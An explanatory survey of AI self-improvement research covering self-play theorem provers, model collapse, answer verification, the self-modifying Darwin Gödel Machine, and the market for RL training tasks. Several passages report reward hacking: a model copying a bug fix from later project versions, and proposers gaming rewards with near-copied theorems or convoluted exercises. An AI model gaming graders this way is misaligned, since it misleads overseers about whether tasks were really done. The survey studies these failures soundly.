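The solver proved at least 47% of the new statements, which gave it far more to learn from. After 241 million attempted proofs and 3.6 million new statements, STP had proved 28.5% of the collection, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier system. In a cleaner comparison using Isabelle, another proof language, Dong and Ma continued training the solver from several stages of STP's training, with and without new statements. Performance grew faster with the new statements.

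STP's exercises spread outwards from theorems the model already knows. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) work out when such a process can continue. They treat theorems as points in a network, and link two theorems if every solver of a given type would succeed at them about equally often. The proposer moves at random from a theorem to one of its neighbours. The number of theorems the solver can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds if at least some fixed share of the links from any finite set of theorems lead outside that set.

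A line of theorems, each linked to the next, fails this condition. The number of theorems that can be reached from a starting point grows slowly with each step, from 1 to 3, 5 and 7. If every theorem has three neighbours and the paths never rejoin, the condition holds and the number grows from 1 to 4, 10 and 22.

Chen and Li assume, but do not show, that mathematics is connected in this way. Even if it is, the new theorems might just be longer and longer arithmetic problems. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few links of something the solver can prove. By this measure, a solver that knows six theorems across two areas can score higher than one that knows six in a single area. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP narrows to particular topics, with its new statements tending to cluster around them even when the starting theorems vary.

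DeepMind's AlphaProof first trained on 80 million statements that software had translated into formal language, according to Nature Asia (2025). *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes a second stage for the hardest problems, in which the system generated millions of variants of a single problem and trained on them while trying to solve the original. AlphaProof and a separate geometry system solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a result Google DeepMind (2024) described as silver-medal standard.

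### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, also aimed exercises at unsolved theorems, but they kept training the proposer and ran the loop for much longer than earlier studies of language models. They measured how many theorems a model could eventually prove from a fixed set of 3,323 targets in Lean, ranging from school to undergraduate level. They had already removed theorems that were easy for existing provers, and as many unprovable ones as they could identify.

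DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a Lean model with 7 billion parameters, supplied the starting point for three roles: a proposer, a solver, and a guide that rates the exercises. Each round has four steps:

1. For every target not yet proved, the proposer reads the target and writes a simpler, related theorem.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each exercise, and Lean checks them.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, leaving out any theorem it proved in more than half of its attempts.
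4. The proposer trains on a reward that combines difficulty with the guide's rating.

If *s* is the solve rate,

proposer's reward = (1 − *s*) × guide score.

The first factor becomes zero if the solver never succeeds, or if the exercise is among the easiest 30% in the round. The guide rates relevance to the target from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and

guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + 1 if no premise is redundant.

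A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the score zero. If the solver proves an exercise in two of eight attempts, and the guide rates its relevance 4 and its complexity 0 and finds no redundant premises, the reward is 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. If the conclusion were instead a convoluted list of unrelated alternatives, the reward would be zero, even if the difficulty suited the solver well.

Bailey and colleagues fitted the same kind of S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues used for ordinary RL, here to the share of targets that the solver had proved at least once. The fitted ceiling for Self-Guided Self-Play was 67.1%, 7% higher than for the best of three RL methods without exercises. Self-Guided Self-Play passed that RL ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. RL alone had left 1,346 targets unproved after 4 million generated answers. Self-Guided Self-Play had proved almost 10% of these after 8 million, which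 is twice the compute, but its gains on these targets began early in training.

After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover could in four attempts at each. The comparison favors the small model, which had by then made about 1,600 attempts at each unsolved target and trained along the way. The large model might have benefited just as much from the same attempts and training. The 67.1% was also measured on the targets themselves rather than on problems held back from training, so it doesn't show how much better the model became at mathematics in general.

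### Removing one part at a time

Bailey and colleagues then ran versions of the system with parts missing or changed:

| Version | Exercises produced | Result on the targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RL alone | None | Baseline |
| Proposer not shown the targets, no guide | Many difficult ones | No better than the baseline |
| Proposer shown the targets but never trained, no guide | Fewer usable ones as the solver improved | Better than the baseline |
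| Proposer shown the targets and trained, no guide | The most solvable ones, but increasingly convoluted | Ceiling of 65.5% |
| Full method | Fewer solvable ones, but simple and relevant | Ceiling of 67.1% |
| Full method with a different solver algorithm | Mostly ones the solver always or never proved | No better than that algorithm alone |

Showing the proposer the targets made the clearest difference. Two versions had no guide and rewarded only difficulty. Both used the same solver algorithm and one exercise per unsolved target, but only one let the proposer read the targets. In that version, the solver proved substantially more targets than with RL alone. The other version brought no gain, even though its exercises were well posed, suitably hard and reliably marked. The supply of problems was therefore a limit in this experiment, but only problems related to the targets helped. The unrelated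 exercises may have taught the solver other mathematics, which this experiment did not measure.

The evidence that the guide helps is weaker. The guide raised the fitted ceiling by 1.6 percentage points. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the main curve on random halves of the data, the ceiling varied by 1.1%. If both ceilings are about that uncertain, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, which is as large as the measured difference. The version with the guide still led throughout training, and the exercises show a plausible reason.

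Without the guide, the proposer increasingly wrote exercises with conclusions of the form "A or B or C". Over 80% of its exercises eventually had this form, compared with under 10% of the targets, and its average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's. For one target about side lengths, the full method produced a version that assumed an ordering of the sides, a case that a proof of the target needs, while the method without the guide produced a convoluted string of alternatives. The solver could prove more of these convoluted exercises, so the supply had increased by a simple count.

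The untrained proposer wrote useful exercises at first, but the solver soon mastered the kinds the proposer could write. With few usable exercises left, training became much like RL alone. AlphaProof also uses a fixed proposer, a version of DeepMind's Gemini model, and this experiment suggests that such a proposer eventually stops producing useful exercises. That may matter less for AlphaProof, which can generate millions of variants of one problem.

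The last comparison changed the solver's learning algorithm to CISPO, a method similar to GRPO. The solver's answers quickly lost their variety, so it tended to prove an exercise every time or never. Exercises at either extreme earn the proposer no reward, so the proposer stopped learning, and the solver's ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO without exercises. Good problems and a good learning algorithm were complements here, because the exercises raised the ceiling only for a solver that kept trying different proofs.

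Bailey and colleagues also ran STP on the same targets. STP was ahead at first, but Self-Guided Self-Play overtook it after about a million generated answers. STP starts from theorems the model has already proved, which may explain why its early exercises were more useful than its later ones. The two systems also train their solvers differently, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

### Rewarding measured progress

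The guide predicts whether an exercise will help. A more direct test is to train on the exercise and measure the improvement, as Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) do with a system called SOAR in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*. They collected competition mathematics problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed 128 times in a row, then used half for training and half for testing.

The proposer writes questions with answers, in sets of 64. A copy of the solver trains on each set for ten steps and then attempts a sample of the hard training problems:

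reward = accuracy after training on the set − accuracy before.

SOAR repeats this four times for each set and averages the results, because a single short training run is noisy. It then returns the solver to its earlier state, unless the recent average reward exceeds one percentage point, in which case it keeps an improved copy as the new starting point. SOAR never shows the proposer the hard problems, so the reward is the proposer's only information about them.

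Sundaram and colleagues then trained fresh solvers on the hard problems with various exercises added. The hard problems came from two collections, MATH and HARP. The table gives the percentage of test problems that the solver got right at least once in 32 attempts.

| Added to the hard training problems | Hard MATH problems | Hard HARP problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Nothing, but four times as many attempts per problem | 12.4 | |
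| 128 exercises from a proposer rewarded for difficulty | 14.1 | 9.6 |
| 128 to 256 exercises from SOAR | 18.9 | 12.3 |
| 128 human-written MATH problems | 21.8 | 11.9 |
| 6,750 human-written MATH problems | 22.0 | 16.2 |

Extra attempts at the hard problems helped much less than suitable exercises, so good problems were the scarcer input here. Results varied a lot between runs. The standard deviation on MATH was about 5 points for SOAR and 7.5 for the proposers rewarded for difficulty, one of which, out of three, wrote almost useless exercises. By one measure of variety, exercises from the proposers rewarded for difficulty covered about 11 distinct concepts, compared with 28 for SOAR and 35 for an untrained proposer.

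Only about a third of SOAR's exercises came with a correct answer, although nearly two-thirds were well posed. The difficulty-trained proposers gave correct answers 55% of the time, yet their exercises helped less. This is surprising because Pu and colleagues found that faulty exercises could destroy a model's performance. SOAR's solvers may have avoided this because they also trained on real problems with reliable answers, which could correct errors learned from faulty exercises.

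Training the proposer did not make it better at solving the hard problems, so writing a useful exercise seems to be a partly separate skill from solving the problem it leads to. A model may know enough calculus to write simple exercises on the chain rule but still fail a hard question that uses it. If this holds more widely, models could write the exercises they need to learn to solve problems well beyond their current ability.

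Compute could substitute for human problem-writing here, but the method used a lot of it. Each SOAR run took 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, and yielded at most 256 exercises. Training on a random sample of 128 human-written MATH problems worked at least as well on the MATH test and about as well on HARP.

*All Life is Problem Creation* applies the same principle to mazes. Its proposer earns a reward for the solver's gain on a target task. The proposer first tests the solver on a few diagnostic mazes and uses the results to adapt to it. Solvers learned faster from the resulting mazes than from training directly on the target mazes, even though the two kinds looked different.

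*CompassPlay* (2026) estimates the gain without a trial training run. The method uses gradients, which describe how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect its error on a problem. Let *g* be the gradient for an exercise and *g*_target the gradient for the target problems. After a small training step of size η on the exercise,

fall in error on the targets ≈ η (*g* · *g*_target).

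CompassPlay rewards the proposer according to the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 if practising the exercise would move the weights in the same direction as practising the targets, 0 if the directions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. It ignores the size of the gradients, so the proposer can't get a higher reward just by writing exercises with large gradients.

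One test used the programming exercises from Absolute Zero, with 32 mathematics problems and their solutions as targets. CompassPlay raised average scores over three runs by 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics compared with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. CompassPlay takes longer per step, so its leads shrink to about 1.0 and 0.7 points when both methods are limited to 69 GPU-hours. The mathematics scores varied by nearly 3 points between runs, so the advantage there is uncertain.

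*CompassPlay* also reports beating SOAR with less compute, but the test used a reimplementation of SOAR that ran once, for only 20 steps, and finished with a lower score than the untrained model. This is weak evidence of how well the original works.

The second test used the 3,323 theorems from Self-Guided Self-Play. The proposer started from a theorem the solver had already proved, and its target was the gradient for that theorem's proof. The proposer could therefore earn a high reward by copying the theorem. By round 75, 96% of the exercises eligible for a reward were near-copies. In an earlier sample, 77.5% were the same theorem with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty almost eliminated the copying.

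With this correction, CompassPlay proved as many targets in 93 rounds as training with a difficulty reward did in 150, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. After 150 rounds, CompassPlay had proved 2,031 targets (about 61%), compared with 2,010 (about 60%) for the difficulty reward. Better-chosen exercises saved compute, but with one run per method, there is little evidence that they increased the final number of targets proved.

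### Where the targets come from

In all of these experiments, people supplied the targets in advance, so none of the systems determined which mathematics was worth learning. The 3,323 theorems came mostly from a collection of mathematics problems written by people. SOAR needed several hundred hard problems with answers, and CompassPlay's programming test used 32 worked solutions. Bailey and colleagues also read the exercises from a long trial run, identified flaws, and rewrote the guide's instructions by hand to give exercises with those flaws lower scores.

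This is a serious objection to calling them self-sufficient, but targets are easier to supply than a whole curriculum. In Lean, a target can be a statement that nobody has proved, so people can set goals they don't know how to reach. Targets from one collection can also help a model solve problems from another. On a third collection, OlympiadBench, the share of hard problems solved within 32 attempts rose from 6.9% to 10.6% with exercises that SOAR developed for MATH, and to 12.0% with those it developed for HARP. These figures varied by about 3 points between runs.

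Self-Guided Self-Play did not run out of targets either, since about a third remained unproved at its fitted ceiling. Some of these may be impossible to prove, because software translated them into Lean and the error checks were imperfect. For the rest, the difficulty was finding a path to them from what the solver could already do. Bailey and colleagues expect that larger proposers would write better exercises, and that the guide would also have to learn as the targets got harder. Both changes would add optimization power and thereby increase the supply of useful problems.

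Other systems give the proposer human material without setting a target. SPICE, which Liu, Jin and colleagues introduced in 2025, draws on a corpus of documents, while the guided version of R-Zero uses a few human examples. Bailey and colleagues group both with methods that ground exercises in real data, but note that SPICE still rewards exercises according to the solver's success rate. Documents can widen the range of topics but don't show which exercises would help with a particular unsolved problem. With a small set of examples, the proposer may also copy them. Sundaram and colleagues left sample questions out of SOAR's instructions because the proposer often copied them in early trials.

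The objection about targets becomes stronger as models improve. Humans have written far more theorems than a small prover can prove, but a model that has mastered the textbooks needs open problems. Dong and Ma doubt that there are enough open problem statements to train a model that could then solve others, particularly more advanced ones. Outside formal mathematics, the proposer must supply more than a problem statement. A programming exercise also needs tests, and a robotics exercise needs a simulated world and a way to score the robot's actions.

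## Synthetic data plateaus and the need to check answers

Language models can write their own training text and exercises, which researchers call synthetic data. A model that learns only from the output of earlier models tends to get worse, so self-improvement needs something from outside as well as computing time. This could be fresh data or a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones.

### Model collapse

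Model collapse is the decline that occurs when each generation of a model learns from data the previous generation produced. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes an early stage, in which models lose information about rare cases, and a late stage, in which their output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. The main cause is that any finite sample leaves something out, though limits of the model and the training procedure can also contribute.

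Sampling alone is enough to cause collapse in a very simple case. Suppose people's heights follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), and the "model" is just an estimate of the curve's mean and variance. Each generation draws *n* heights from the current curve, computes their mean and variance, and passes these two numbers on as the next curve. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, write this as

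new mean = old mean + a random error with variance (old variance / *n*)

new variance = old variance × χ² / (*n* − 1)

where χ² is a random number that averages *n* − 1. The variance is therefore multiplied each time by a factor that averages 1, and it might seem that nothing should be lost. But random factors don't cancel out when they multiply. A rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves only 75% of the starting value. Over enough generations the variance goes to zero, and the mean settles at some arbitrary height. With 100 samples per generation, the median standard deviation is about 60% of the original after 100 generations and about 8% after 500.

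Suresh and colleagues prove that the number of generations this takes grows roughly in proportion to *n*. They also find that the time a model takes to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word appeared in the original text. Collapse could therefore be very slow for a model trained on an enormous sample. For self-improvement, the order in which things disappear matters more than the speed, because the rare answers that tend to disappear first include the model's occasional solutions to the hardest problems.

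Shumailov and colleagues tested Meta's OPT-125m language model by having each generation rewrite the training text for the next. Later generations were worse at predicting the original text, but the decline was minor when a random 10% of the original data was kept in each round. Their method of generating text favoured the most probable continuations, which probably sped up the loss of rare material.

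### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that nobody deletes the old internet when a model adds text to it. They compared replacing the data in each generation with adding the new data to everything that came before. For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, the errors can be worked out exactly. If *c* is the error of the first model, trained only on real data, then after *n* generations

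error when replacing = *c* × *n*

error when accumulating = *c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) < 1.65*c*

After 100 generations, the squared error is 100*c* with replacement and about 1.64*c* with accumulation. The data from generation *i* make up 1/*i* of the accumulated set, so their noise adds *c*/*i*² to the squared error. The sum of these terms never exceeds 1.65*c*.

The same happened with small language models trained on children's stories. Their error rose from generation to generation when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell slightly when the stories accumulated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so a fixed reference protected the models even though no human had written it. Accumulation worked less well for a model that generated faces. Its error still rose slowly, and the faces gradually lost details such as glasses.

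Accumulating data prevents collapse and keeps a model near its starting point, but improving the model requires something else. In the regression example, every later model is still worse than the first.

More compute can partly replace the original data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) considers a model that only estimates the mean of a Gaussian. If the synthetic sample doubles in every generation, the error never exceeds twice the error from real data, but by the tenth generation the sample is about a thousand times its original size.

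In 2026 researchers still disagree about how serious the problem is. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving with scale. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, consider collapse inevitable in a purely synthetic loop and list remedies such as keeping enough real data and filtering out synthetic text. Part of the dispute is about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues speak of collapse only when error grows without limit, while others use the word for any loss compared with real data. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,250 papers, conclude that closed loops degrade but that no practical system has to be completely closed. Nobody has yet established how much outside material a system needs.

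Carefully made synthetic data can work very well. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a collection of almost 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) that language models generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A model with 600 million parameters, trained only on this collection, beat two otherwise identical models, one trained on English Wikipedia and the other on educational documents. It scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests, even after the other two were given extra training in answering questions.

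That is strong evidence that rewriting data can make it more useful, but the system did not improve alone, because a stronger model had taught the generators how to write questions and answers. The researchers also had to impose variety, because prompting one large model with changing instructions produced a narrow range of questions. They drew six properties at random for each question, including its type, its complexity and the kind of user asking it. The finished model still lagged on tests of broad knowledge that the chosen articles did not cover.

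### Whether a closed system can create information

There is a more general argument against self-improvement in a closed system. Let *W* be something we want to know about, *X* some data about it, and *Y* anything produced from *X* alone. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that

*I*(*Y*; *W*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *W*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Exercises that a model writes from what it has learned are a case of *Y*. They can't reveal more about the world than the model's training data did, however many of them it writes.

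This argument would also imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because it started from the rules of chess, which fit on a page. Yet it ended up with superhuman play, stored in megabytes of network weights. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trace the error to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. For example, the number 8,051 completely determines its prime factors, 83 and 97. An observer with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from being told the factors, but anyone else would be saved the work of finding them.

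Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for observers with limited computing power. Among all the programs that can run within a time limit *T*, take the one that minimizes

length of the program + expected length of the data when encoded with its help.

The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure the observer can learn. The other term measures what still looks random. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between a model's error curve as it trains on the data and its final error. The area is small if the model learns everything at once or never learns anything, and large if it keeps improving for a long time.

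They tested this on cellular automata, rows of cells that each switch on or off according to a fixed rule based on the states of the cell and its two neighbours. They gave a language model a random starting row of 64 cells and had it predict the row after 48 updates.

| Rule | What it produces | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | A simple repeating pattern | Everything, quickly |
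| 30 | Output that looks random | Nothing |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable patterns | More and more, as compute increased |

The three programs are almost identical and took the same compute to run, yet only rule 54 produced much structure to learn. So computation can create material for a learner, but the amount depends heavily on the choice of problem. High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful for any particular task.

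The data-processing argument is therefore weak in mathematics, programming or chess, where the rules determine the answers and the difficulty is working them out. It still applies to facts that no available rule determines, such as the result of a drug trial, which a model can learn only from an experiment.

Outside feedback supplies the missing information in small amounts. If a solver succeeds with probability *p*, a verdict of right or wrong carries on average

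−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

A pass/fail check on an answer gives an average of 1 bit of information when the model solves the problem half the time, but only 0.08 bits when it solves it 1% of the time. A proof checker's verdict gives new information to any real model, although an observer with unlimited computing power could have worked it out. A laboratory result would be new even to that observer.

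### The generation-verification gap

Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes many trial divisions, but checking them takes one multiplication. If a model is likewise better at recognizing good answers than at producing them, it can filter its own output and learn from what remains. Song and colleagues (2024) called this advantage the generation-verification gap. In its simplest form,

gap = accuracy of the answers the model keeps after checking − accuracy of all its answers.

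Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 40 are right, 50 contain mistakes it can spot and 10 contain mistakes it can't. It discards the 50 with mistakes it spots and keeps the other 50, so accuracy rises from 40% to 80% and the gap is 40 points. If training on these answers raises the model's own accuracy to 80%, the next round of checking removes nothing. The gap is then zero, so a better checker would help but writing more answers wouldn't.

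Song and colleagues found that one version of the gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. If this holds generally, optimization power improves the checker as well as the solver, and larger models would partly relieve a shortage of checking.

*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) tests how much checking synthetic data helps by varying only the checking. A small model learned some arithmetic tasks and then generated training data for a successor. Without checking, the successor did worse than the original model, even with 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the original had trained on. When a perfect checker selected the examples, accuracy nearly doubled. But the perfect checker had the correct solutions, which a system working on unsolved problems would not have.

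*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses filtering synthetic data with an imperfect outside checker, such as a person or a better model. In a linear-regression setting, filtering improves the model at first, but over many rounds the model converges on the checker's own estimate. Unless the checker is perfectly reliable, the gains level off and may reverse. In the example of the 100 answers, progress likewise stopped at the mistakes nobody could spot.

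### Learning from a majority vote

A model without a separate checker can still train on its own majority answers, as R-Zero's solver does. Shafayat and colleagues (2025) found that with this kind of self-training, performance improved early on and then collapsed.

A simple calculation explains both the early gains and the later failure. Suppose each question has one right answer and one plausible wrong one, and the model answers nine times. If each attempt is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right 73% of the time, but with probability 0.4 it is right only 27% of the time. Voting therefore reinforces whichever answer the model already favors. At first this mostly helps, because the model becomes more reliable on questions it usually gets right. On the others, it learns to make the same mistakes more consistently. Eventually the model can earn the full reward by giving the same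 answer to every question.

R-Zero's falling label accuracy fits this pattern, although Pu and colleagues' experiments suggest that a solver rewarded for agreement can do well as long as its exercises are sound. Chen and colleagues report from other research that when a model's confidence determines its reward, training tends to reinforce the mistakes it is most sure of. In another experiment, models from three companies criticized and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of change per round fell by 55%, and the revisions mostly reworded earlier versions. A single outside check in the third round got them making progress again.

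### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A test suite provides that kind of outside check for software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming agent that rewrites its own code. The agent's name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible to find for real AI systems, so the Darwin version makes the change and tests it.

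The agent consists of a language model, which stays fixed, and the surrounding code that gives the model its tools and instructions. Only this code changes. The system keeps an archive of agents, starting with one, and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads records of its own attempts at the test tasks and proposes a new feature.
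3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of tasks in existing software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. When Zhang and colleagues let only the original agent make the changes, progress soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents had become better at improving themselves.

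The system chose its best agent using the same tasks on which its scores are based, which tends to inflate them. But the improvements carried over to another benchmark, Polyglot, where the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9%, twice the original agent's score. The better code also complemented a stronger model. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not improve the original code's score of 19%, but the evolved code reached 59.5% with the newer model.

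The Darwin Gödel Machine found its own research problems in the sense that it decided which feature to try next. It could do this because its test tasks provided a steady supply of failures to learn from and a way to judge every change. People had written those tasks and removed the unsolvable ones. Zhang and colleagues also had to assume that an agent with a higher benchmark score is better at modifying itself. They leave it to future work to evolve the tasks along with the agent.

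Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues ran related systems for longer and found that the search stalled under a fixed test. Once the agents were good enough, the evaluator scored them all about the same. Their Red Queen Gödel Machine therefore improves its evaluators as well as its agents. Evaluators can change only at checkpoints during the search. A new evaluator replaces the old one only if it does better on a set of examples with known answers, and the system then erases the old evaluator's scores.

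One test of the Red Queen system was writing research papers, with four AI reviewers as judges. At about the same cost, the average acceptance rate was 21.8% with a fixed evaluator and 38.8% with evolving ones. One of the judges came from the Red Queen system, but without it the rate still rises from about 26% to 42%. Most of this rise comes from a single reviewer, and acceptance by an AI reviewer is weak evidence that a paper is good. On mathematical proofs the gains were small, and a hand-built system still produced more proofs that were fully correct. But using about five times as many tokens on the search raised paper acceptance only from 38.8% to 40.5%, so in this case better evaluation helped far more than more searching.

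Iacob and colleagues point out that the known examples stop the evaluators from drifting, but also limit the evaluators to what those examples can measure.

### Schaul's three conditions

In 2024 Tom Schaul, a researcher at DeepMind, set out what a closed system would need in order to keep improving. As Chen and colleagues summarize the argument, such a system can master any ability if it meets three conditions:

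- Its feedback is informative enough and agrees with what we actually want.
- Its experience covers a broad enough range of situations.
- It has enough capacity to learn from that experience.

These conditions correspond closely to a good checker, a good supply of problems and enough optimization power. To provide the feedback and the breadth, Schaul proposed "language games", in which models interact under rules that also determine a score. The conditions describe what would be sufficient but not which of them is hardest to meet.

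Chen and colleagues argue that self-improvement is limited by feedback. They rank checkers from most to least reliable: formal proof checkers, running code against tests, AI judges, and a model's own confidence. Across their survey, systems with more reliable checkers showed stronger self-improvement. They describe this as an observed pattern, not a measured law. Problem supply could also explain it, because mathematics and programming have both the best checkers and the largest stocks of ready-made problems.

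A reliable checker is also not always enough. The survey describes a programming model whose answers were checked correctly every time by running the code. Its success rate rose at first, but the training process then made it collapse, sometimes almost to zero.

### One shortage or two

A question doesn't count as a problem until someone can check the answer, so a shortage of problems can be a shortage of tasks or of checking. In the arithmetic and paper-writing experiments, better checking improved results with the same tasks, so checking was the scarce part.

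Formal mathematics is the clearest case where progress can stall even though answers can be checked. Lean can already check any formal proof, so a better checker wouldn't help, yet Bailey and colleagues' solver got no better at its target problems from exercises unrelated to them.

In mathematics and much of programming, a shortage of good problems is therefore distinct from a shortage of ways to check answers, but the two are nearly the same in fields where success is hard to define. People can easily list questions about how to run a company better or make a novel more moving, but it is hard to find versions of those questions whose answers can be tested reliably. Anyone who finds such a version has supplied both a problem and a way to check answers to it.

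Research involves both kinds of difficulty. Judging whether a proposed study is sound is a checking task, and Chen and colleagues describe a benchmark for it built from 1,099 research proposals. Twelve leading models consistently overrated the proposals, a problem that better judges could fix. Separately, an autonomous system training a 30-billion-parameter model detected that its internal score kept rising while its results on an outside test did not, and it stopped using the score. The system repaired its own checker, but people had given it the goal.

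Choosing which questions deserve evaluation is a separate ability. A researcher with this ability sometimes abandons a line of work while its results are still improving, because the question no longer matters. The survey proposes testing AI systems for it by giving them deliberately outdated goals and seeing whether they notice. Chen and colleagues say that such a benchmark could be built now, but that nobody has built one.

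## Where AI companies get training tasks and research questions

AI companies buy many of their training problems from outside suppliers, write others themselves, and use models to generate more. Their research questions still come mostly from their own staff. Companies publish little about either, but prices, interviews and a few outside tests give some idea of where the shortages are.

### The trade in tasks and environments

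For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at leading AI companies, newer labs and startups that build RL environments. They describe creating tasks and environments as a key bottleneck for improving models, because much of the compute spent on RL would be wasted without varied, well-made tasks.

A task consists of an instruction and a grader, which checks the model's work. An environment might be a copy of Airbnb's website with invented listings. One task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom place in a certain city on certain dates, and the grader compares the model's answer with the right one. A copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, but in programming each task usually has its own environment. This might be a software project with a known bug and a set of tests that pass only when the model has fixed it.

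Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 companies selling RL environments. Almost all had fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Larger data firms such as Surge and Mercor recruit doctors, lawyers and finance professionals to write tasks in their own fields. AI companies also build environments in-house, partly to keep their training priorities secret.

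Realistic settings for training tasks can themselves be scarce. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent. Kourabi and Patel believe buyers have acquired defunct startups just to get private code they can turn into programming tasks.

Barber and Denain's interviewees gave these rough prices, apart from the website figure, which comes from Kourabi and Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis:

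| Purchase | Typical price |
| --- | --- |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Close copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One supplier's contract for a quarter | Often six or seven figures |

Exclusive rights to a task or environment cost four to five times as much as shared ones.

### Why good tasks are hard to buy

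One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and controlling quality was hard. For example, contractors may have a language model write the tasks they are paid to write. Another founder said that the company's revenue was limited only by the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality. If so, customers want more good tasks than the company can supply, which is direct evidence of a shortage. But people who sell tasks have a reason to describe them as scarce.

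AI companies are short of good training tasks in particular fields, especially office work and long programming projects. Bad tasks are plentiful, and a researcher at one lab complained that many suppliers have AI write buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training. Mathematics tasks are also easy to produce, but one founder said that practice on them doesn't transfer as well to other abilities.

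Interviewees worried most consistently about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. A model asked to fix a bug might look through later versions of the project and copy the fix. Training then reinforces the cheating. One founder said that making a grader hard to cheat takes many rounds of revision.

Tasks must also be the right difficulty for the model. Several interviewees wanted a solve rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. With a solve rate of 2%, a model has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts and a 92% chance in 128. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer. Some buyers still include a few tasks that the model never solves, because it may become able to solve them later in training. These buyers might drop a task once its solve rate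 reaches about 70%.

### How much compute a task uses

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that AI companies should pay far more for each task. They work at Mechanize, which sells RL environments, so they would benefit if companies agreed. Their estimate has four steps:

1. In August 2025, one attempt at a leading-edge task produced about 100,000 tokens. At a growth rate of five times a year, this would reach 500,000 a year later.
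2. A model makes 64 attempts at each task, or 32 million tokens in total.
3. At $15 per million tokens, the price that customers paid for output from the model Grok 4, one training run spends $480 of compute on the task.
4. If the company uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400.

The same calculation gives $96 per run and $480 in total for the shorter attempts of August 2025. Erdil and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense for a company to save money by buying a $100 task if it will spend $2,400 on compute for that task. They predicted that prices would reach a few thousand dollars per task within about a year, but most of the prices Barber and Denain heard were lower.

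The compute figure may be too high, because $15 per million tokens is the price to customers, not the cost of running the model. The price is the right measure only if the company could otherwise have sold the same computing capacity. If running the model cost $5 per million tokens, the total would be $800.

The argument also depends on how much better an expensive task is. Suppose a company spends *s* on making each task and *c* on the compute to train on it, and that the learning from a task grows in proportion to *s*^*a*, where *a* is between 0 and 1. A fixed budget buys a number of tasks proportional to 1/(*s* + *c*), so

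total learning ∝ *s*^*a* / (*s* + *c*), which is highest when *s* = *ac* / (1 − *a*).

If *a* is 0.5, doubling the money spent on a task raises the learning from it by 41%, and the best price when compute costs $2,400 is also $2,400. If *a* is 0.1, doubling the money raises learning by only 7%, and the best price is about $270. Erdil and colleagues did not measure anything like *a*, but in this simple model the best price rises in proportion to the compute cost, as they predicted.

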